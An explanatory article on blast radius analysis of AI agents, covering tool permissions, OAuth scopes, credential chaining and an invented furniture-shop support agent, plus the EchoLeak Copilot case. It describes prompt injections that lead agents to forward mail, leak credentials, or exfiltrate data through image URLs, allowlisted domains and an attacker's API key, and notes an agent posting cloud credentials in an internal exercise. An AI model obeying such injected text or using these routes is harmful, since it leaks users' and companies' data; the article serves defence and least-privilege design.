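# Blast radius analysis of AI agents: what tool permissions and delegated credentials allow after a hijack

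## What blast radius analysis asks about an agent

Blast radius analysis is a method for judging the worst an AI agent could do if it started obeying an attacker. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act on other systems, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a cloud account. The agent's blast radius is everything the attacker could read, change, send or destroy through it.

The analyst examines an agent's tools, credentials and network access to work out what it could do if hijacked, and mostly ignores its intended job. If a company installs an assistant to summarise mail and gives it a credential that also permits sending, the analyst treats it as an agent that can send mail.

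### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software and giving it descriptions of the functions it may use, called tools. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and the values to run it with, and the software runs the function and adds the result to the text in front of the model. For example, if someone asks an office assistant when Friday's flight leaves, the assistant might make one call to search the mailbox for "flight" and another to open the airline's confirmation, then answer.

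The user's question, the developer's instructions and the airline's email all reach the model as text in the same stream, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which text the model should follow. Prompt injection exploits this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines it as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Suppose the airline confirmation is a forgery containing an instruction, in white type, to find password-reset messages and forward them to a stranger. The assistant may follow that instruction as though it were part of the task. The attacker needs no account or password here, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. A successful injection is a hijack, meaning the attacker controls what the agent does.

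### Tokens, scopes and service accounts

How far a hijack goes depends on the agent's credentials. Modern services usually give software an access token instead of a password. The token is a string of characters that the software attaches to each request to prove it is authorized. Anyone who holds the token can generally use it until it expires, which for many tokens is after about an hour.

A refresh token is used to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. It lasts much longer than an access token, which may expire within hours. Refresh tokens are why a phone's mail app still fetches messages months after the owner last typed a password. A thief can likewise keep using a stolen refresh token until it expires or somebody notices and revokes it.

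Users commonly grant these tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets software access an account without the password. When the user clicks "connect", the service shows a consent screen and issues the tokens if the user agrees. The permissions on that screen correspond to scopes, which are named permissions attached to the token. A scheduling app might request permission to view a calendar's events but not to delete them. The calendar service would then refuse any deletion the app attempted with that token, whatever the reason for the attempt.

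A delegated token lets software act for one user, within that user's permissions. A photo-printing website that a customer connects to her online albums can fetch her pictures but not her neighbour's. The token's scope limits the kinds of action the software can take, and the user's permissions limit what those actions can affect. So a trainee and a head of finance can grant an agent identical scopes and expose very different files.

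A service account belongs to the software and has its own permissions, whoever is using the software. An office's nightly backup program, for example, logs in under its own account, which can read everybody's files because the program has to back them up. An agent that queries a database through a service account has the same rights whether the question came from a director, a temp or an attacker's email. Some systems avoid this by exchanging the user's token for a new one as a request passes from service to service, so that the user's limits still apply.

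### Why the analyst assumes a complete hijack

Blast radius analysis considers the damage a hijacked agent could do and, unlike most risk assessments, leaves out how likely the hijack is. The analyst assumes that the attacker chooses every tool call, fills in every value and reads every result. An instruction in the agent's prompt such as "never email anyone outside the company" then offers no protection, because the model no longer follows it, but a mail-server rule that blocks outside addresses still works, because the server applies it to whatever the model writes. The analyst also treats any password or token in the prompt as already known to the attacker. SC Media, in an article produced with the list's publisher, likewise reports advice that developers should assume outsiders can discover an agent's hidden instructions and should keep credentials out of them.

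That publisher is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks. A new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models, came out in August 2026 and makes the same assumption. It advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody does fool the model.

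The reason for giving up on prevention is technical. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation for prompt injection "lowers probability without reaching zero", because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that largely solved SQL injection. In SQL injection, attackers type database commands into web forms. Parameterised queries send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, said in the same article that practitioners three years earlier had expected prompt injection to be largely avoidable with care, like SQL injection, but that he now regards it as unavoidable.

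A low probability of success per attempt also offers less protection than it seems to when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Suppose a filter stops 999 injection attempts in every 1,000. If each attempt has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 emails and more than 99% for 5,000. Real attempts are not independent, so the true probability is higher if the attacker learns from failures and lower if they keep resending a message the filter recognises.

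Public incident records don't provide a better estimate either. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on raw incident counts, but practitioners voted it first. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if injections seldom did much harm, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, they are a poor basis for estimating how likely a company's own agent is to be hijacked.

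An agent's permissions are much easier to establish than its behavior. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. An analyst can look up a token's scopes, and those scopes stay the same when the vendor swaps in a new model. The same analysis covers accidents, since an agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder is using the permissions a hijacker would have used.

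Because of this assumption, the result is an upper bound and does not measure how exposed an agent is. An agent that reads only documents written by staff can have the same blast radius as one that reads mail from strangers, but the second is the more urgent worry. Citadelo, a penetration-testing firm, accounts for exposure in the checklist in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which instructs teams to map every place where untrusted content can reach the model and decide what the worst outcome would be for each.

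### Excessive agency

Blast radius analysis looks for the weakness that OWASP calls Excessive Agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition, defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, regardless of what made the model malfunction. The entry attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and Citadelo reports that the 2026 edition keeps all three causes.

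An agent has too many functions when its tools can do things its job does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository may pick a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. A team may also switch to a better tool during development and leave the old one connected. Open-ended tools are the worst case. If an agent needs to write a file and the developer gives it a tool that runs any command on the machine, an attacker who hijacks the agent can use that tool to do much more than write files.

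A tool has too many permissions when the credential it connects with allows more than the tool needs, even if the tool's own functions are limited. OWASP gives the example of a tool that only needs to read from a database but connects with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. In another OWASP example, a tool meant to open the current user's documents logs in through a privileged account with access to every user's files.

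An agent has too much autonomy when it can take high-impact actions without anyone checking them, such as using a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

OWASP illustrates all three with a mail assistant. The assistant only needs to summarise incoming messages, but its plugin can also send mail, so a malicious email can get it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by using a plugin that only reads mail, connecting with a read-only OAuth scope, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. Limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

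These fixes are not interchangeable. A read-only plugin protects the mailbox only while the attacker has to work through the plugin. An attacker who obtains the token can call the mail service directly, limited by the token's scope. Manual approval depends on the reviewer reading every draft carefully, even after dozens in a day.

### What the 2026 ranking is worth

Excessive Agency rose from sixth place in the 2025 edition of OWASP's ranking to third in 2026, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. Only Unbounded Consumption, OWASP's term for uncontrolled use of computing resources, climbed further, from tenth to sixth. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, describes Excessive Agency as a matter of which tools, credentials and scopes an agent can reach.

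Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail to sort. Wilson gave these figures in an interview with ReversingLabs, and Invicti reports the same ones, but OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents in its own announcement. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of each entry's final score, and the incident data made up the rest. The project leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should be able to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely, but should not reshape the whole list.

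So the third place mainly reflects expert opinion, and many of the experts sell security products. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, as Constantin notes. The result is stronger because the vote matched the incident record on Excessive Agency, which it clearly did not do on prompt injection. This is a decent reason to examine permissions early, but it doesn't show how often attackers hijack agents or how much a particular company's agent could reach.

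According to Invicti, OWASP's list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The Excessive Agency entry in the first list refers readers to the agentic list.

### Older roots

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described a remedy for excessive permissions called least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compared it to the military's need-to-know rule. Their principle of complete mediation says that systems should check every access to every object for authority. OWASP now recommends it by name for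 requests that agents make to other systems. Phones use a version of least privilege when an app has to ask for access to the camera or contact list, and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells app makers to restrict a language model's phone permissions in the same way.

Cloud engineers borrowed the term "blast radius" from explosives to describe the share of customers or systems that one failure can affect. Amazon Web Services divides some large services into independent cells so that a bad update takes down only one cell. Security teams then adopted the term for what an intruder could reach with one stolen credential. Unlike a faulty update, which breaks whatever is in its way, an attacker looks over everything within reach and picks the most valuable part.

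Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with shrinking an agent's reach. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it makes it less capable and less secure. He also argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. The first point concerns how much power to grant, and an organisation that accepts it could still want to know what it has granted. The second point, if anything, supports starting from permissions, because an analyst can inspect them before the agent runs.

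The practical obstacle is that enterprises cannot limit permissions for AI components they have not listed, and very few have a defensible inventory of the ones that can act on their systems, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by Mend.io, which sells tools for this purpose. The post suggests asking whether each component can call tools, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to.

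## The analysis step by step, on an invented support agent

This example uses an invented online furniture shop with 50,000 customers. One of its support workers looks after 300 of them, and the shop has given her an AI agent. The agent reads and sends her mail, reads the company's shared files, corrects customer records and issues refunds of up to $200 each. The shop uses Gmail for mail and Stripe, a payments company, for refunds, and both work as documented.

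An analyst who wants to know this agent's blast radius works through six steps:

1. List the agent's tools and credentials.
2. Find the effective permission of each credential, meaning what the service will really allow.
3. Sort the possible actions into reads, reversible writes, sends and irreversible actions.
4. List the internal systems the agent can reach.
5. Follow any secrets the agent can read.
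6. State the worst outcomes and what would cap them.

### Tools and credentials

The analyst copies the list of tools from the agent's configuration, because a product description may leave some out. The analyst then checks each tool's code for limits and notes which credential the tool uses to connect.

| Tool | Limits in the tool's code | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | None | The worker's Gmail token |
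| Send mail | None | The same Gmail token |
| Read shared files | None | The worker's read-only token for the file store |
| View and edit a customer record | The worker's 300 customers only | A service account for the customer database |
| Issue a refund | $200 per refund, 100 refunds an hour | A Stripe key |

The limits in the middle column are lines in the shop's own code. Gmail, Stripe and the database do not enforce them.

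Some teams add a column for whether the agent needs each tool. *Agent Blast Radius*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends this and says that before launch, teams should remove anything that is irreversible and not clearly necessary. The shop's agent needs all five tools, so the column wouldn't help here.

### What each credential permits

The worker's two tokens are delegated, so they allow only what her own rights and the software's scopes both permit. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap the effective permission. The file token's scope covers every file in the company, but the worker's rights narrow this to her team's folders and whatever colleagues have shared with the whole company, which can be many files in an old file store.

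For mail, the developers chose the gmail.modify scope because it covers both reading and sending. It also allows moving messages to the trash, which neither of the agent's mail tools does. An attacker could use this permission to hide a customer's complaint or a security alert. According to Google, permanently deleting messages without going through the trash requires a broader scope. The developers could have requested two narrower scopes, gmail.readonly and gmail.send, and the agent would have worked just as well.

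The worker's rights do not limit the service account, so the database lets it open and edit all 50,000 customer records.

The Stripe key is a restricted key with only write permission for refunds. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that each type of resource can be set to none, read or write. There is no setting for an amount, so the $200 limit exists only in the refund tool. Stripe does limit refunds for all users. According to its *Refund and cancel payments*, the refunds on a charge can't total more than the original charge, and the money can only go back to the original payment method.

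Settings pages and documentation can be wrong or out of date, so a few of these conclusions are worth testing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a monograph on running such systems, recommends trying one permitted and one prohibited action with the agent's ordinary identity. At the shop, an engineer could log in to a test copy of the database with the service account and try to open a customer record that belongs to another worker. If the record opens, the limit of 300 exists only in the tool.

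### Tool reach and credential reach

Tool reach is what an attacker can do through the agent's tools, within their built-in limits. Credential reach is what anyone holding the agent's credentials could do by calling the underlying services directly. For the shop's agent, credential reach is much larger. The customer tool gives access to 300 records, while the service account gives access to 50,000. The refund tool refunds at most $200 at a time, while the key can refund a $3,000 dining set in one request.

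Tool reach is the right measure only while the attacker has to go through the tools. A shell, which is a tool that runs any command on the machine, removes that restriction. Developers often add one so that an agent can process spreadsheets or write small programs. The other tools' code usually reads its credentials from a settings file or the machine's environment variables. If the shell runs on the same machine and has access to them, the attacker can print the database password with one command and use it to copy the whole customer table with another. The customer tool's limits don't apply because the attacker never calls that tool.

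Anthropic had this problem in a service that runs its Claude models as agents for customers. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an early design ran the code Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials, so an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment." An attacker could have used the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic considered narrower tokens but didn't want to rely on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could do with a limited one, so it moved the tokens out of the container. When Claude calls an outside tool, a proxy fetches the right token from a vault and makes the request, so Claude never handles the token. A hijacker can still use the tools, but can't bypass them by stealing those tokens.

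A leaked token has the same effect as a shell. Suppose the refund tool fails and returns an error message that includes the Stripe key. An attacker who controls the agent can have it email the message out, then use the key to send requests to Stripe from another computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar theft in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside address, which the agent did in 24 of 25 runs.

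A leak can also give the attacker more time. A hijack may end when the worker closes the session, but the Stripe key works until somebody expires it. Delegated access can also last beyond the session. Microsoft tells developers to assume that an application with any delegated permission also has offline access through refresh tokens.

The shop could limit where its key works. Stripe's *API keys* describes access policies that block requests from any address outside a list of known servers. That would make the key useless on the attacker's own computer, but it would not stop an attacker with a shell on the agent's server, because those requests would come from an approved address.

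The shop's agent has no shell, and its developers keep the credentials where the model can't read them. The analyst should still record both what the agent can reach through its tools and what its credentials allow. If a developer adds a shell next month, the number of customer records the agent can reach could grow from 300 to 50,000 without anyone changing a permission.

### Four classes of action

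The analyst now sorts what the agent could do by how hard it would be to put right.

A read copies data into the model's context and changes nothing. A reversible write changes something that the company can restore. A send moves a message or data to somebody outside the company. An irreversible action is one that nobody can reasonably undo, such as paying out money or destroying the only copy of a file.

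The class often depends on factors outside the action. Editing a customer record at the shop is a reversible write because the database makes nightly backups that the service account can't change or delete. If the account could delete them, the same edit would be irreversible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends separate identities for production and recovery for this reason. It notes that a team can test this separation directly, although no study has measured how often shared credentials cause losses.

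Refunds belong with the irreversible actions. Stripe lets a business cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in its dashboard. If somebody noticed the attack quickly, they might be able to cancel the last few refunds.

Sending mail can't be undone either. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agents' permissions and trustworthiness, uses it as an example of an action with the highest irreversibility. Putting it in a separate class is useful because the harm depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that can send mail but can't read anything private can embarrass the company or spread spam, while one that can also read private data can leak everything it reads. The tianpan.co post classes reading the wrong records as recoverable, but that is true only if the agent has no way to send data out, including through channels that aren't listed as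 tools.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or open to the outside world. Under the standard, software should assume that an unlabeled tool can write, destroy and contact outsiders, and that repeating a call may have further effects. The labels are only hints, and software should treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An analyst can use them to decide which tools to look at first, but would still have to read Stripe's rules to classify the shop's refund tool.

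### Internal systems within reach

In addition to credentials, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts network routes and any service that acts on the agent's behalf as sources of access. The analyst therefore checks which systems the agent's server can connect to, whether or not a tool uses them.

At the shop, the server can connect to the four services behind the tools and to a stock system in the warehouse. The stock system has no login and accepts requests from any machine on the internal network, because its builders expected only employees to be there. None of the agent's tools can query it, but an attacker with a shell could change the stock level of every product.

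The outside addresses on the server's approved list need the same check. An outside researcher reported this problem to Anthropic in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to function. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as granting access to every function available there. The analyst therefore needs to list what the service at each address will do for anyone with an account.

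### Following the secrets

Some of what an agent can read will let it read more. A password in a shared document may open another system, which may contain further passwords. The analyst follows these chains with a simple algorithm:

1. List every credential the agent holds.
2. Search everything those credentials can read for passwords, keys, tokens and login links.
3. Add any that still work to the list.
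4. If step 3 added anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In symbols, let *C*₀ be the credentials the agent starts with, and let *S*(*C*) be the working credentials that somebody holding all of *C* could read. Then

*C*ₙ₊₁ = *C*ₙ ∪ *S*(*C*ₙ),

and the analyst stops when *C*ₙ₊₁ = *C*ₙ. This always happens eventually, because the company has a finite number of credentials and every pass except the last adds at least one. The search in each pass uses the whole set because two credentials can sometimes open together what neither opens alone, such as an encrypted file and the password to it.

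The shop's agent starts with four credentials. The analyst first searches the mailbox for password-reset links, which give the same access as passwords, but finds none because the worker signs in to everything through the company login. The customer records contain nothing useful either. The shared files include a three-year-old document about moving the website to a new host. An engineer pasted in a deployment key that still works and shared the folder with the whole company.

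The second pass therefore starts with five credentials. The new one opens the shop's build system, a hosted service that assembles and publishes the website. The build system keeps its other secrets in a vault that this key can't open, so this pass finds no more credentials and the search ends.

With the key, an attacker could publish a changed checkout page that copies customers' card numbers as they type them. The agent has no tool for the build system, but the attacker only needs the agent to read the document and email the key out. Nobody at the shop decided to give a support agent control of the website, and reading the agent's scopes would not reveal that it has this control.

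Forgotten keys like this one are common. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that about 28% of incidents start entirely outside code repositories, in places such as Slack and Confluence. These incidents are more likely to be critical, because people paste credentials into messages and tickets when something urgent has broken. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Machines that build and test software deserve particular attention in a real search. They made up 59% of the 6,943 machines compromised in one attack that GitGuardian studied, and the whole group held 33,185 different secrets.

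Following credentials from system to system predates AI agents. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) described "identity snowball attacks", in which an intruder on one computer uses the privileges of the people logged in there to take over others. In a test at an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, the paper's system let administrators cut the number of machines that could start a large attack by 96%. An agent that reads shared files is a similar starting point, except that the intruder finds the next credential in a document.

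The search in step 2 is the weak part of the algorithm. Scanning software recognises keys in a standard format well, but it is bad at recognising passwords that are only described in words, such as "same password as the printer". A missed secret makes the blast radius look smaller than it is, so the analyst's result is an upper bound only if the search was complete.

### The money and the records

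The refund tool allows 100 refunds an hour of up to $200 each. If an attack begins at the start of the working day and nobody checks the refunds until the end, eight hours later, the shop can lose up to 100 × 8 × $200 = $160,000. Limiting the agent to 20 refunds a day reduces the maximum daily loss to 20 × $200 = $4,000. The worker rarely issues more than a dozen refunds in a day, so the limit would hardly affect her.

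The $200 limit on each refund doesn't cap the total refunded on a charge. Stripe allows several refunds on the same charge until they add up to the original amount, so an attacker can refund a $900 sofa in five steps. The limit on the number of refunds is what reduces the loss.

The shop would lose the $160,000, but the attacker wouldn't necessarily gain it, because refunds go back to the cards that customers paid with. To profit, an attacker would have to order furniture first and keep it after the refund. That makes the attack less attractive to a thief, though not to someone who wants to hurt the shop. The shop would also lose the processing fees on the original sales, which Stripe doesn't return.

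If the refund tool enforces the daily cap, an attacker who gets the key can bypass it along with the $200 limit. Stripe can enforce limits on its own side. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that block a refund or hold it for a reviewer when it exceeds a certain amount or when requests arrive too quickly. Only one active rule can apply to an action, but a rule can combine conditions, so the shop could have one that blocks a refund if it is over $200 or if there have been too many in a set period. Stripe also lets its customers tag a restricted key as belonging to an AI agent, and by default a reviewer must then approve every refund made with it. The shop's developers created an ordinary key, so this default doesn't apply.

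Blocking is the safer of the two settings. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Approving refunds is a different task, so the figure may not apply, but a reviewer with 800 refunds to check in a day is unlikely to study each one.

Ordinary permissions don't limit how fast an agent acts, which can cause harm even without an attacker. Shi and colleagues discuss the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent reportedly got many users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen in December 2025. The users had asked it to grab tickets and flash-sale goods, and the agent tapped the screen so fast that the services treated it as a bot. The phone's software only checked that the agent had permission to tap.

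*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical version of a cap that the agent uses up as it acts. For an agent *p*, the maximal blast radius is

BRₘₐₓ(*p*) = R(S(*p*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ βₘₐₓ(*p*) − β_consumed(*p*)}.

Here R(S(*p*)) is everything in the agent's scope, blast(*r*) is a weight between 0 and 1 for each resource, βₘₐₓ is the agent's total budget and β_consumed is the amount it has already used. At any moment the agent can reach only the resources in its scope whose weight fits within the remaining budget. If the shop sets the budget at 1 per day and each refund uses 0.05, the agent can't issue any more refunds that day after the twentieth. The definition also requires the system to update the budget before each action. Otherwise, an attacker could send 50 refund requests at once, and all of them might pass the check before the count changed.

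The worker's own rights cover 300 customer records, while the service account can read all 50,000. Copying either set would be a privacy breach, but the larger one would expose every customer the shop has. A limit of 100 lookups an hour helps much more against the larger breach. An attacker would need three hours to copy 300 records but 500 hours, or almost three weeks, to copy 50,000, which gives the shop a reasonable chance of noticing. A better fix is to replace the service account with a token that carries the worker's own rights, so that the database refuses the other 49,700 records even to an attacker with a shell.

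The deployment key needs no cap, because the agent has no use for it. The shop should revoke it.

### The finished table

| What an attacker could do | Class | Through the tools | With a shell or leaked credentials | What would cap it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the worker's mail | Read | Whole mailbox | The same, until somebody revokes the token | Nothing that leaves the agent able to do its job |
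| Move her mail to the trash | Reversible write | Not possible | Whole mailbox | The two narrower Gmail scopes |
| Send mail in her name | Send | Any address | Any address | A mail-server rule on recipients and volume |
| Read shared files | Read | Everything she can open | The same | Access to the support folder only |
| Read customer records | Read | 300 | 50,000 | A token with the worker's own rights |
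| Edit customer records | Reversible write | 300 | 50,000 | The same token, with backups kept out of reach |
| Issue refunds | Irreversible | $160,000 in eight hours | Any charge in full | A Stripe rule allowing 20 refunds a day, at most $200 each ($4,000) |
| Change stock levels | Reversible write | Not possible | Every product | A login on the stock system |
| Publish a false checkout page | Irreversible | Whole website, after mailing out the key | The same | Revoking the key |

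The shop can restore its old checkout page in minutes, but it can't recover stolen card numbers, so the last row counts as irreversible.

### Whether every agent looks critical

One objection is that this method makes every agent look critical. Almost any useful agent can read something private and send something somewhere, so an analyst who assumes a complete hijack and looks for the worst outcome will always find a bad one. A company with 40 agents will rate all 40 critical and not know where to start.

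This criticism of labels is fair, and it applies to some scoring systems. Shi and colleagues score the risk of an action as the highest of its scores for the confidentiality of the data, the irreversibility of the action and the scope of its impact. Taking the highest prevents a mild score from hiding a severe one. But sending an email already gets the top score for irreversibility, so an agent that can send only one email a day to one customer scores as high as the shop's agent with all its credentials.

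The scope measure is more useful by itself. One definition the survey takes from earlier work is the set of all resources that somebody can access in a permission graph, a map of who can reach what. An analyst can count the resources in these sets and compare them. The shop's agent begins with a mailbox, the shared files, 50,000 customer records, the refund system, the stock system and the website. After the fixes in the table, it has the mailbox, one folder, 300 records and the refund system. Both versions would get a red label, but the second is plainly safer. The graph does not record amounts, so it shows no difference between $160,000 and $4,000 in refunds, and the analyst has to add the caps separately. Reversibility also distinguishes agents. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to it.

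The blast radius leaves out how likely a hijack is, so the objection is also wrong to treat it as a measure of risk. The analyst should estimate that likelihood separately. Shi and colleagues describe their permission score as "strictly impact-oriented" and score the trustworthiness of the agent's inputs and plans separately. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) also separates impact from probability. It gives every service a weight and defines the impact of a compromise as the total weight of the services the attacker can then reach. It then multiplies the impact by the probability of that compromise.

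Suppose the weight of the shop's customer database is the number of records an attacker could open, and the chance of a hijack that gets hold of the credentials is 1% a year. The expected loss is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 records a year. With the worker's own token, it is 0.01 × 300 = 3 records a year. To match that through better injection defences, the shop would have to reduce the chance of a hijack from 1% to 0.006%, and it would have no good way to check that it had succeeded.

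The 1% is made up, and a real company would struggle to replace it with a measured figure. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, one of its earlier 2026 models, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in a prompt injection benchmark, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt. The estimate for one model therefore varies about fiftyfold depending on whether the attacker can keep trying and adapt.

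The objection is right about one row of the table. An agent that answers a person's mail has to read that mail and send replies, and no cap can remove the danger without stopping the agent from doing its job. Many office assistants will have this row, so it won't help a company rank them. The company might be able to rank them by how exposed each one is to strangers' messages and what else it can reach.

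## Microsoft 365 Copilot: one user's read access and an unlisted way to send

In early 2025, a stranger could get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing its user, even though Copilot couldn't send email. Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, answered questions using its user's mail and files. Being unable to send email made it look much safer than the furniture shop's agent. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Microsoft disclosed it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

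*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack relied on ordinary use of the product. The attacker sent the user an email with instructions worded as a routine request to the recipient. When the user later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included a web address containing confidential data, and the program displaying the answer contacted that address automatically. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

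Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen earlier leaks, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Aim Labs makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such flaw in a major AI application to need no specific action from the user.

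### What Copilot could read

Copilot finds material for its answers through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's data in Microsoft's cloud. According to Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot can search the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chat history, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites.

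Copilot reads with the user's own access, like software that holds a delegated token, so hijacking a receptionist's Copilot could not expose the finance director's mailbox. EchoLeak also did not let the attacker change or delete anything. Ravia writes that the attack completely compromised "data integrity", which normally means protection against unauthorised changes, but every step he describes copies data.

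A single attack would probably have taken much less than the user could read. According to Ravia, an attack could leak only what was in the model's context, which includes the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the conversation, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. If the user had asked about parental leave, the context might have held the leave policy and a few emails. In practice, a web address also holds only a few thousand characters, enough for a password or a paragraph but not a mailbox.

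The blast radius is still everything the user can read, because an attacker can send more emails and wait for the user to ask more revealing questions. In August 2026, Lahav's *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* described how a malicious document could remove the need to wait by giving an attacker a live channel into a user's Copilot session. The attacker could send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. This is close to the complete hijack that blast radius analysis assumes.

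### Overshared files

A file is overshared when more people can open it than need to. Someone in human resources might put a salary spreadsheet on a SharePoint site that the whole company can read, because setting up a narrower group takes longer. The spreadsheet may cause no trouble for years because nobody knows it is there. But Copilot's search can find it even if neither the user nor the attacker knows its name. Aim Labs, for example, asked in its email only for the most sensitive information in the context.

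Oversharing also gives the attacker more people to target, and compromising any one of them is enough to steal the shared file. Suppose 2,000 employees use Copilot, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of an attack that takes everything they can read. If only one manager can open a spreadsheet, the chance of it being stolen in a year is 0.1%. If all 2,000 employees can open it, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The 0.1% is invented, and real attacks often hit many people with the same message, so they aren't independent and the second figure would be lower.

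Ravia believed that no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. An administrator could still have reduced what it exposed by closing old SharePoint sites and removing company-wide access from files that only one team used. These steps would also limit what an intruder could read with an employee's stolen password.

### Sending without a send tool

Copilot's answer was text, but the program displaying it could treat part of that text as an instruction to load an image. To load an image from the web, a browser requests it from a server using an address, which can contain extra text that the server's owner can record. Companies use this to find out who opens their newsletters, by giving the invisible image in each copy a different address. In EchoLeak, the extra text was the user's confidential data, which the attacker's server received with the request, even if it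 sent no image back.

Microsoft had tried to prevent this with a classifier that screened incoming content for prompt injections, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that allowed images only from approved domains. The classifier missed Aim Labs' email, and the filter missed some forms of link. The approved domains included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the user's browser contacted Microsoft and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker. Claude Cowork's network filter had the same weakness.

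An analyst who sorted Copilot's tools into reads, writes, sends and irreversible actions would have found no sends and concluded that a hijacker could read data but not take it away. The analyst therefore has to look for send channels, meaning every route by which data can leave, whether or not it is listed as a tool. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless, and counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link. These are the main kinds to look for:

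| Send channel | Where the data travels | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | In the web address | The user clicks |
| Image in an answer | In the image's address | A program displays the answer |
| Link preview | In the address a server fetches to build the preview | Somebody posts or displays the link |
| Web search or page fetch | In the query or address | The agent makes the request |
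| Calendar invitation | In the title, description or attachment | The agent invites an outside guest |
| Write to a shared place | In a public ticket, comment, code repository or shared document | The agent saves it and the attacker reads it later |
| Code the agent runs | In any network request the code can make | The code runs |

The calendar and shared-place rows are easy to miss because tool lists usually label them as writes. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had no function called "send", but it could read text that strangers had posted in public, open private repositories, and propose public code changes containing what it found there.

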